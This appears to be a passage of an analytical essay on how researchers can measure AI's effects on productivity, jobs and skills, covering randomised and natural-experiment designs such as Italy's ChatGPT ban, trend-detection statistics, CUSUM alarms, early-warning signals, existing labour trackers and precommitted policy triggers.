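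METR's latest design compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training script run faster. The researchers randomly gave them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

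Assigning a fixed task stops people from choosing what to submit, but the result is the difference between two models, not between AI and no AI. Researchers could multiply the results of several such comparisons to cover a longer period, but the errors would accumulate. If five comparisons each had an independent standard error of 20%, the combined estimate would have a standard error of about 45%. Researchers would also need an initial comparison with work done without AI, and the best one available for experienced developers is the disputed 2025 trial.

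### Why encouragement loses its power

Researchers can also leave the choice to the participants. In an encouragement trial, they randomly offer some people or firms a free subscription or training and let the rest do as they like. They then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used AI. If the offer matters only because it changes who uses AI, and AI has the same effect on every user, then

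measured effect = true effect × difference in use between the groups

Suppose AI cuts employment by 2% at firms that use it, and firms' yearly employment growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. For 80% power, each group needs 2 × (2.8 × 20 / measured effect)² firms:

| Difference in use | Measured effect | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 2 points | 1,600 |
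| 50 points | 1 point | 6,300 |
| 25 points | 0.5 points | 25,000 |
| 10 points | 0.2 points | 157,000 |

Wide adoption limits how much a trial can change AI use. If 90% of firms use AI without any offer, even an offer that persuades all the others creates a difference in use of only 10 points. The measured effect is then a fifth as large as it would be with a 50-point difference, so the trial needs 25 times as many firms to detect it as reliably.

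Researchers can divide the measured effect by the difference in use to estimate the effect on firms that adopted AI because of the offer. At 90% adoption, these firms are the most reluctant tenth, which may be very different from the rest. The division also magnifies small errors. A free subscription saves a firm money, and suppose that alone raised employment by 0.1%. The final estimate would be off by 0.2 points if the difference in use were 50 points, but by 1 point if it were 10 points, which would hide half of the 2% effect.

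At 90% adoption, paying people to stop using AI could create a difference in use of up to 90 percentage points between groups, but it would be expensive. In a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. If that means a month's salary, someone paid $10,000 a month would want about $2,900, and paying 500 such people for a year would cost about $17 million. A trial that paid only the median amount would again lose the people who rely on AI most, because they would want more.

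METR considers the 29% figure weak evidence, partly because the answers varied widely and nobody had to act on them. It suggests repeating the question and actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month. If researchers chose those respondents at random, they would get a more reliable price and a comparison group from the same study.

### The designs that remain

| Design | What it identifies | Main threat | How long it stays possible |
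|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised discounts or access for firms | The effect on firms that adopt because of the offer | Other firms adopt anyway | Until most firms have AI, then only for better versions |
| Staggered rollouts in schools and agencies | The effect of getting a tool earlier | The keenest sites go first, or staff at waiting sites use other AI | Until the last site joins, then again with each new tool |
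| Volunteers who delay adoption | The effect on people willing to wait | Those with most to gain refuse or drop out | While enough typical people will still wait |
| Outages and national bans | The effect of suddenly losing AI | People switch to other tools, and the loss is brief | Indefinitely, but researchers can't plan them |
| Comparisons by intensity of use | The gap between heavier and lighter users | People choose how much to use AI | Indefinitely |
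| Adoption surveys linked to official registers | How users' jobs and pay change relative to non-users' | Users differ from non-users | While non-users remain, then only by intensity |

Randomized discounts were most promising in AI's first years. In October 2025, Chandar proposed that an AI company offer cheaper subscriptions to randomly chosen firms, ideally from the early days of the technology, and track those firms for months or years. An AI company could do this easily because it sets the price and can see its customers' usage. It would also have a stake in the result, so outsiders should hold the data and decide how to analyze it beforehand.

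Schools and public agencies have a chance that most firms don't, because they often introduce a tool in stages anyway. A lottery for the order costs little and stops the best-run schools from going first. The analysis still needs care. Suppose AI raises test scores by 2 points a term for as long as a school has it:

| Effect of AI on scores so far | Start | After term 1 | After term 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
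| Schools with AI from term 1 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| Schools with AI from term 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

In the second term, scores rise by 2 points in both groups. An analyst who compares the late schools with the early ones will report an effect of zero, although AI is helping in every school. The analyst has to compare them with schools that are still waiting for AI, and after the second term there are none. From then on, the analyst can't measure later effects of AI, such as a slow loss of skill, unless some schools wait longer.

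Even when everyone uses AI, researchers can still compare people who use it more with people who use it less. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied a company where by August AI agents were working six interactive hours for every hour an employee worked. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. Following the same people removes fixed differences between them, such as talent, but not differences in timing, because an engineer may take up a new agent just when a project needs a lot of code written.

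Comparing heavy users with light users can miss most of AI's effect. If the first hour of daily AI use raises a person's output by 10% and each further hour adds 1 percentage point, the gain from six hours of use is only 3 points larger than the gain from three. A study comparing people at those two levels would find a small effect or a null result, and would not measure the 10% gain from the first hour.

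Linking surveys to registers, as in Denmark, gives much better outcome data than asking people about their own pay, but it doesn't create a comparison group where there is none.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Several studies have already examined the best-known ban, in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns and allowed it again on 28 April. The ban is a useful natural experiment because its timing was unrelated to how Italian firms were doing.

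Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared developers in Italy with developers in Austria, France and Spain before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. They used public records from the code-sharing site GitHub for more than 36,000 people, covering four working days on each side of the ban. On an average day, 23.1% of them produced something. The estimated effect of the ban on this share was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.76, which is a null result.

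The 95% interval for the effect of losing ChatGPT runs from −0.9 to +2.1 points, or from a 4% decrease to a 9% increase in productive days as a share of the average. That is fairly informative about the first week. Italians closed about a third fewer "issues" (reported bugs or requests), but this was the only significant change among the ten outcomes tested, and one such result could easily be chance.

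In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban and found an effect. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4% and the learning of new programming languages by 8.4%. Getting it back raised knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%.

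Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few, since software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing. That's plausible, and it would mean the earlier null result came from measuring too soon. But over a longer window, more events unrelated to ChatGPT can affect the results. The studies also disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT, perhaps because its faulty code had been slowing them down, while Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners' productivity gained most from having it.

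The later estimate also implies a large effect on users. If 30% of Italian developers used ChatGPT by the time of the ban and all of them lost it, an average fall of 6.4% means a fall of 21% among users. If half of those users got round the ban, the fall among the other half would be 43%, which is hard to believe of a chatbot that was four months old. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches jumped for VPNs, services that can make a user appear to be in another country. GitHub Copilot also remained available. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such switching and concluded it was too limited to matter much.

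These studies are less precise than their samples of tens of thousands of developers suggest, because the ban hit only one country. Anything else that affected Italian developers that month would look like an effect of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis for the week before the ban and for the same pre-Easter week in 2022, and found little effect. Those placebo tests help, but two are not enough to show how often Italy diverges from its neighbours by chance.

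Kreitmeir and Raschky's first draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), shows why fast results call for caution. It used hourly data on about 8,000 professional users and reported that output fell by around 50% in the first two business days, but their 2024 paper replaced it.

A ban today would also measure what people lose without AI, which may differ from what they gained by adopting it. Suppose a developer produced 100 units a month before AI, produces 120 with it, and after two years of relying on it could manage only 90 alone. A ban would reduce monthly output by 30 units, even though adopting AI had raised it by only 20. The loss and the gain were probably close in Italy, since people had had only four months to become dependent. Outages don't measure the gain from adoption either, because they usually last hours and so mostly capture annoyance and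 postponed work. A programmer who waits until the evening for the chatbot to come back loses little work over the week.

### Baselines that nobody can collect later

Tax offices and statistical agencies will keep recording pay and employment, so economists can go back to those figures in 2035. Researchers more urgently need baselines for outcomes that nobody records by default.

The need for an early baseline is clearest for measuring how well people work without AI, because they have to be tested before they start to rely on it. For many programmers it is already too late, but schools, hospitals and courts still have staff who have hardly used AI. The baseline sample doesn't have to be large. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, testing 1,000 people estimates the average with a standard error of about half a point. Researchers should keep some questions secret so that they can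 reuse them years later.

Researchers also need records of who used AI, when and how much. Chandar suggests counting users, conversations or tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. People's memories are a poor substitute for such records. Workers in METR's 2026 survey recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial, which was under way at the time, found that AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial covered different people, and value is not the same as speed, but nobody can now check what the workers recalled.

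Data on individual tasks are even scarcer. Chen and Meng note that testing how AI changes the gap between strong and weak workers would require records of people in the same occupation doing the same tasks over time, and that such records don't yet exist at scale. A law firm could start keeping them by logging how long each contract review takes and how many errors a second reader finds.

Older AI models can also serve as a baseline. METR was able to compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 only because both were available. If companies keep retired models available to researchers, a trial in 2030 could still compare new models with those from 2026.

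Every child will still start out as a non-user. But children starting school in 2030 will have parents and teachers who use AI, so studying them can't show what childhood was like before it.

### When is it acceptable to withhold AI?

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues consider it improbable that anyone will run a randomised experiment that deprives firms of a potentially important benefit. Such an experiment is easier with a tool that people don't have yet. If a city can train staff in only 20 of its 60 schools each term, it can choose them by lottery without taking anything away from the schools that wait. It is also unclear whether waiting is a loss, because pupils given an ordinary chatbot did worse in the Turkish mathematics exam than pupils with only textbooks.

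Taking away a tool that already works is harder to justify, especially when it could harm other people. If a radiologist agrees to work without AI for a year, patients face a higher chance of a missed tumour without having agreed to it. Researchers can instead test doctors on stored images. Employees also need protection, because they haven't really volunteered if their manager signed up the whole department.

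Medical trials often stop early when one group is clearly doing better. An AI trial that did this after a month could record only the early gain, because users may do better from the first week while their unaided skills decline over two years. It would be better to agree beforehand on which harms would end the trial, and not to stop it for productivity gains alone.

### Effects on everyone at once

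All these designs compare some people with others, so they miss any effect that reaches everyone equally. If AI makes voters everywhere less willing to believe a video, a trial that gives half of them a chatbot won't detect the change. Randomising whole towns would capture effects that stay within a town, such as competition between local accountants, but not changes in national politics or prices.

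A national ban comes closest to providing a society without AI for comparison. WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023) reports research that found that during Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT, the gap between the prices buyers offered and sellers accepted widened for Italian shares. Everyone who traded those shares faced the wider gap, including people who had never used ChatGPT. But Italians still read websites and bought software that foreigners had made with ChatGPT, and a month is too short for institutions to change.

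Countries where ChatGPT was never available are poor comparisons. Kreitmeir and Raschky's list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which differ from Italy in many ways besides access to chatbots, and China has strong AI models of its own.

The remaining option is to compare a society with its own past, and a study of a single company shows how uncertain that is. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers had 11 weeks, internal data and interviews with about 15 employees to estimate how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when they included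 other companies' models. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic did not allow it to publish had several plausible interpretations. A country is more complex than a company, and no one runs a benchmark of its public trust or political influence every few weeks.

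## How soon can a slow drift be detected, and when should it prompt action?

If a country's own past is the only comparison left, researchers will have to look for AI's effects in long-run trends. A slow trend can take years to stand out from ordinary fluctuations, and some changes become very hard to undo in the meantime. Entrenchment is the point after which reversing a change is very costly or impossible. Monitoring can prevent lasting harm only if

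time to detect + time to respond < time to entrenchment

Staff turnover is one way to estimate the time to entrenchment. For example, a benefits office might hand its casework to AI and stop training people to do it unaided. If the office can rebuild the skill only while at least half of its experienced caseworkers are still there to teach it, it has about 13.5 years when 5% of those remaining leave each year, and about 6.6 years when 10% leave. If funding and training new staff takes three years, the office has to notice a problem within about 10.5 years in the first case and 3.6 in the second.

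### How long a trend takes to show

To find a trend, researchers usually fit a straight line to a series of readings. The standard error of the line's slope is about √12 × noise / n^(3/2), where *n* is the number of readings and the noise is their standard deviation around the line. As with any minimum detectable effect, the drift must be 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of detection. Solving for *n* gives

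number of periods ≈ (9.7 × noise ÷ drift per period)^(2/3)

Suppose the office tests its caseworkers without AI once a year. The average score varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 5 points and is falling by half a point a year, or 0.1 standard deviations. The formula gives (9.7 × 10)^(2/3), or about 21 years, to detect the decline. That is too late in both cases, since the score would have fallen by more than 10 points by then.

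If the office tests monthly with the same noise in each reading, detection takes about 111 months, or 9.2 years. That is soon enough if 5% of caseworkers leave each year but not if 10% do. The office can speed up detection further:

| Monthly testing | Years to detect the drift |
|---|---|
| As above | 9.2 |
| With half the noise | 5.8 |
| With the starting level already known | 5.8 |
| With both | 3.7 |

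Knowing the starting level helps as much as halving the noise, because the researchers no longer have to estimate the level and the slope from the same readings. This assumes they have good records from before AI and know when the drift could have begun. Halving the noise would take four times as many tests a month if the noise came only from sampling. Even with both improvements, the office would narrowly miss the 3.6-year deadline.

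The ratio of drift to noise also matters when choosing an indicator. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, calculated how long 14 American stations would need to have a 90% chance of detecting a 5% change per decade in ultraviolet radiation. The times ranged from 15 years in Salt Lake City to 24 in Bismarck. They point out that a quantity expected to change only slightly may still be the first to show a detectable change, if it varies little for other reasons.

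### Why real trends take longer

The formula assumes that the error in each reading is independent of the last, which is rarely true of social data. A recession that lowers one month's employment usually lowers the next month's too. Such errors produce runs of low readings that look like a trend, and each extra reading adds less information.

If the errors in neighbouring months have a correlation of *r*, the detection time is multiplied by about [(1 + r) / (1 − r)]^(1/3). A correlation of 0.5 lengthens the 9.2 years to about 13, and 0.8 lengthens it to 19. At 0.9, detection takes about 25 years, and monthly readings are hardly better than yearly ones.

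Changing the measuring instrument also delays detection. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a jump of unknown size halfway through a record lengthens the detection time by roughly 50%. Ignoring the jump is worse, because it can create a false trend. If a 7-point jump, like the one that followed the Census Bureau's new question about AI, came in the middle of ten years of otherwise flat data, the fitted line would rise by about 1 point a year.

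Agencies can limit the damage by asking the old and new questions side by side for a while. In one ten-year example from the same paper, a jump of unknown size made the standard error of the trend about 1.8 times as large. Good information about the size of the jump reduced that factor to 1.2.

### An alarm that updates every month

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed to notice a small, lasting change while readings are still coming in. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture notes, explains the method. The analyst first expresses each reading as a number of standard deviations above its normal level. The analyst then subtracts a reference value, *k*, which is half the size of the shift the chart is meant to catch, and adds the result to a running total:

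new total = max(0, old total + reading − k)

The total goes back to zero whenever it would turn negative, and the alarm sounds when it passes a threshold. This invented example uses a reference value of 0.5 and a threshold of 3.5:

| Month | Reading | Reading − 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
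| 6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.3 (alarm) |

No single reading reaches 1.96, so a separate significance test each month would have detected no change. The total was last at zero in month 2, which suggests that the change began around month 3.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to catch a real change. These figures use an approximation from the lecture notes, again with a reference value of 0.5:

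| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a shift of 1 standard deviation | Average delay for a shift of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 50 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| 3.5 | 200 months | 7 months | 22 months |
| 5.1 | 1,000 months | 10 months | 39 months |

An agency that watched 12 independent indicators with the middle threshold would get a false alarm about every 17 months. Correlated errors make false alarms much more frequent. Bourazas shows that a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors instead, although this also slows detection.

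CUSUM works best for a lasting jump. The benefits office's drift of 0.1 standard deviations a year would take five years just to reach the reference value of 0.5. The office would do better with a smaller reference value, though it would then react more slowly to sudden changes.

Repeated significance tests have a similar problem with false alarms. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often researchers would find a "significant" difference between two equally good treatments if they kept testing as the data came in. At the 5% level, the chance is 5% with one test, 19% with ten and 37% with 100. A tracker tested monthly would reach 100 tests in a little over eight years.

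To keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5% over ten tests, researchers have to run each one at about the 1% level. The estimate must then be at least 2.56 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. In Pocock's example of a lymphoma trial, the last of five analyses passed the ordinary 5% threshold but not the corrected one of 1.58%. He calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

This correction requires researchers to decide in advance how many times they will look, but a public tracker may have no end date. "Anytime-valid" methods limit the overall chance of a false alarm however often researchers look. In simulations reported in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), 100 uncorrected looks gave a false alarm 37.6% of the time, compared with about 2% for anytime-valid methods. These methods are generally less likely to detect a real effect than a single test at the end.

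Pocock also advised some secrecy about interim results, because they can change how doctors behave during a trial. A public dashboard can't avoid this problem. If students stop choosing computer science because they have read that young programmers are losing jobs, there will be fewer young programmers regardless of how AI affects hiring.

### Is there a general warning sign of tipping points?

Some researchers hope to get a warning before the average has moved much. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system changes abruptly to a different state, as when a clear lake turns murky. As a system approaches some kinds of tipping point, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which scientists call critical slowing down.

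If a disturbance normally shrinks by half each month, the correlation between one month's reading and the next is 0.5. If recovery slows until the disturbance shrinks by only 10% a month, the correlation rises to 0.9 and the variance of the readings roughly quadruples. In principle, researchers could watch for rising correlation and variance without knowing what was pushing the system towards the threshold.

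This has worked in at least one experiment. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake, and both variance and correlation rose before the lake's ecosystem changed.

Long-term records are less encouraging. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plant and animal plankton in nine lakes. Only four of the 18 combined records fitted the kind of abrupt transition the theory describes, and most indicators predicted change no better than chance. In finance, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) found no critical slowing down before crashes in three American and two European stock indices.

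The signal can also be present but of little use. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) studied the collapse of honeybee colonies in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. Mathematical models of colonies slow down before collapse, and the researchers detected similar trends in temperature records from real hives. But these trends did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature distinguished them slightly better, but still only modestly.

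*Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists three known failures of early warning signals: abrupt shifts without a warning, warnings without a shift, and correlated noise that imitates the signal. Correlated noise is a particular worry with economic data. The warning may also come too late. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), it may appear only very close to the tipping point in systems with several interacting parts.

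Critical slowing down also takes a lot of data to measure. A researcher comparing one five-year run of monthly readings with the next would detect a rise in correlation from 0.5 to 0.7 only about 28% of the time. A gradual loss of skill or influence also may not involve a tipping point at all. I would therefore not be reassured if an AI monitor of this kind gave no warning.

Measuring recovery directly seems more promising than inferring dependence from fluctuations. The benefits office could switch its AI off for two weeks every year and record how many days its caseworkers took to return to their old unaided speed. If that number kept rising, this would be evidence of growing dependence.

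### What the existing trackers would catch

Most existing trackers cover jobs. The Canaries Dashboard, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs with the payroll company ADP, is among the fastest. In Beech (2026), *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a former Labor Department official reviews the American government's sources:

| Source | Timing | What it could catch | What it would miss |
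|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries Dashboard | Monthly | Fewer young workers in particular occupations | Firms that open or close; the self-employed |
| Current Population Survey | Monthly | A broad rise in unemployment | Most changes within a single occupation |
| Unemployment insurance claims | Weekly | Layoffs | Graduates never hired; contractors; people who don't claim |
| Linked worker and employer records | Quarterly, 4–6 months late | Moves between firms and changes in earnings | Occupations |
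| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks | The spread of AI among firms | How much firms use AI and what happens to their staff |
| Tax records | 1–2 years late | Contractors' income | Recent changes |

The Canaries Dashboard follows more than 730 occupations at 25,000 firms. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, it includes only firms with five years of continuous records. It therefore misses the jobs lost when a firm closes because rivals with AI took its customers.

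The lab moves the five-year window forward every month. By the end of 2027 the window will begin after ChatGPT's release, so the lab will have to link successive samples to keep its baseline. The dashboard shows only a correlation, so the first response to an alarm should be to look for other causes.

Detailed data can prevent some false conclusions. Since November 2022, employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by 4.5% a year for women aged 22 to 25 and by 2.5% for men the same age. But young women have also done worse in the least exposed occupations, where their employment grew by 1.3% a year and young men's by 2.7%. The gap between the least and most exposed occupations is similar for both, at 5.8 percentage points for women and 5.2 for men. Young women are more affected mainly because more of them work in exposed occupations.

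The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's 12 *AI Economic Indicators* of explosive growth would be a poor guide to slower harms, since people could lose skills for years without any of the indicators moving. But the lab publishes the rules it uses to rate the evidence from each indicator, which makes it harder to reinterpret an awkward result later.

The Census Bureau holds both firms' answers about AI and the records that link workers to employers, but Beech reports that the two are not connected. This is the biggest gap in the federal data, and it may be one of the easier ones to close. If the two were connected, researchers could see within months whether firms that start using AI then hire fewer people. She also notes that some job descriptions in O*NET, the database behind many exposure scores, date back to 2006.

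Layoff notices would not fill the gap. US law requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, but the notices go to state and local governments, not the federal government. They also don't record reduced hiring, such as a vacancy that a firm never advertised, and most of the early evidence concerns reduced hiring.

Official statistics are also vulnerable to political pressure. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after several disappointing jobs reports. A month later, 40 economists asked the labor secretary for better data on AI's effects, according to HR Brew's *Economists call for more DOL data on AI’s impact* (2025). Having several independent data sources makes it harder for a government to suppress bad news.

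The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth follows the same people for decades, and its next cohort begins in 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving federal survey data collection on AI’s workforce impacts* recommends adding questions about AI before then. If they were added later, researchers would have no initial measurement for the whole group.

None of these sources measures whether people can still work without AI or how much influence people have over institutions. A country with excellent labour statistics could therefore still lack any warning of dependence or disempowerment.

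### What only AI companies know

AI companies have a much more detailed record of use than any survey provides. They can see which tasks people bring to a chatbot, how often people hand over a whole task, and how much each business customer uses the product. The federal business survey records only whether a firm uses AI, so a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department.

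Anthropic used such records to build the exposure measure in Massenkoff and McCrory's study. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* reports that the two economists wanted the measure in place before large effects appeared, because they expect this to be more reliable than explaining a disruption afterwards. They think it will be most useful when effects are ambiguous, since a shock as sudden as COVID-19 would be obvious without it.

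One company's records can mislead, though. If a law firm switches from Claude to ChatGPT, Anthropic's data will show a fall in legal use even if the firm uses AI as much as before. AI companies also have a commercial interest in what the data show, and they can stop publishing voluntary figures at any time.

A reporting law could require every large AI company to supply the same few monthly figures, such as business use by industry and the share of tasks that users delegate entirely. A statistical agency could match these figures to employment records under its usual confidentiality rules. These totals would reveal far less about users than their conversations would. They would not cover AI that firms run on their own computers, so surveys would still be necessary.

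American proposals mostly concern the government's own data. Beech names two bipartisan bills, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, that would create new federal requirements for data on AI's labour-market effects. A House committee has advanced a third bill, the AWARE Act, which would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to compile figures on AI adoption, according to Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*.

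The Labor Department has also announced an AI Workforce Research Hub to produce regular analyses, but was still planning the hub in August 2026. GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* suggests ways for the hub to collect data and analyse them frequently. How much the hub can detect will depend on whether it gets new data or only reanalyses existing data.

### The case for waiting and the case for acting early

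Even good monitoring leaves a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as Collingridge's dilemma, and a null result from a short study does little to resolve it.

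There are good reasons to wait before acting on an apparent drift. Many turn out to be noise, and a government that acts on every alarm will soon lose people's trust. A rule written for the chatbots of 2026 may make little sense for the AI of 2030. Acting can also do harm if it delays the use of helpful AI. If AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find a growth from 28% to 36%, a hospital that performs 10,000 a year and delayed AI by a year would miss growths in 800 more patients.

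The strength of evidence needed should depend on what the proposed measure costs. As a rough rule, a measure is worthwhile if

probability of harm × loss the measure would prevent > cost of the measure

Suppose the benefits office would lose $20 million if its caseworkers lost the ability to work without AI. Having them handle a tenth of cases without AI would cost $2 million and prevent the loss, so it is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 10%. Giving up AI altogether would cost $15 million in lost savings, so the probability would have to be above 75%. Statistical significance is the wrong test for both decisions. The office could reasonably set aside a tenth of its cases long before a trend was significant, but a barely significant trend would not by itself justify giving up AI.

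This favours measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as regular practice without AI, or contracts that let an office change supplier. But even these measures can become hard to remove. A subsidy for trainee jobs, for example, gives employers a reason to lobby to keep it, so such measures should have an expiry date. A precaution that works can also seem unnecessary, because the harm that would have justified it never happens. If some offices start the precaution later than others, researchers can compare the two groups to find out whether it was needed.

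### Triggers stated in advance

A plan for action, like a forecast, should name its indicator and threshold in advance, along with the response. The benefits office might adopt a plan like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| An alarm from one source | Check for changes in the tests or the staff, and double the number of tests for six months |
| Alarms from two independent sources in the same year | Give every caseworker one day a week without AI, for two years unless renewed |
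| A loss confirmed by comparison with offices that adopted AI later | Hand no more work to AI until unaided scores recover |

Requiring alarms from two sources makes false alarms much rarer. If each source has a false alarm every 200 months on average, each has about a 6% chance of one in any given year, and the chance that both do is about 0.3%. But if each source has an 80% chance of detecting a real problem in time, both will detect it only 64% of the time. It therefore makes sense to require one alarm for a cheap response and two for a more expensive one. The two sources also have to be independent, which two analyses of the same household survey would not be.

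The plan should also say who decides when to act. An office that has committed its budget to AI has a reason to dismiss an alarm, so an outside body could run the tests and require a written explanation if the office doesn't act on one. It could also treat missing data as an alarm, since otherwise the office could avoid bad news by cancelling the tests.

A trigger for action is useless if the alarm comes after entrenchment. With 10% of its caseworkers leaving each year, the office has 6.6 years before that happens, but detecting the drift through monthly testing and then responding would take 12.2 years, including three for the response. Waiting for better evidence won't solve this, but the office could gain time by training new caseworkers. If it trained enough to reduce the net loss to 5% a year, it would have 13.5 years, and monthly testing would probably detect the drift soon enough for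 it to respond.
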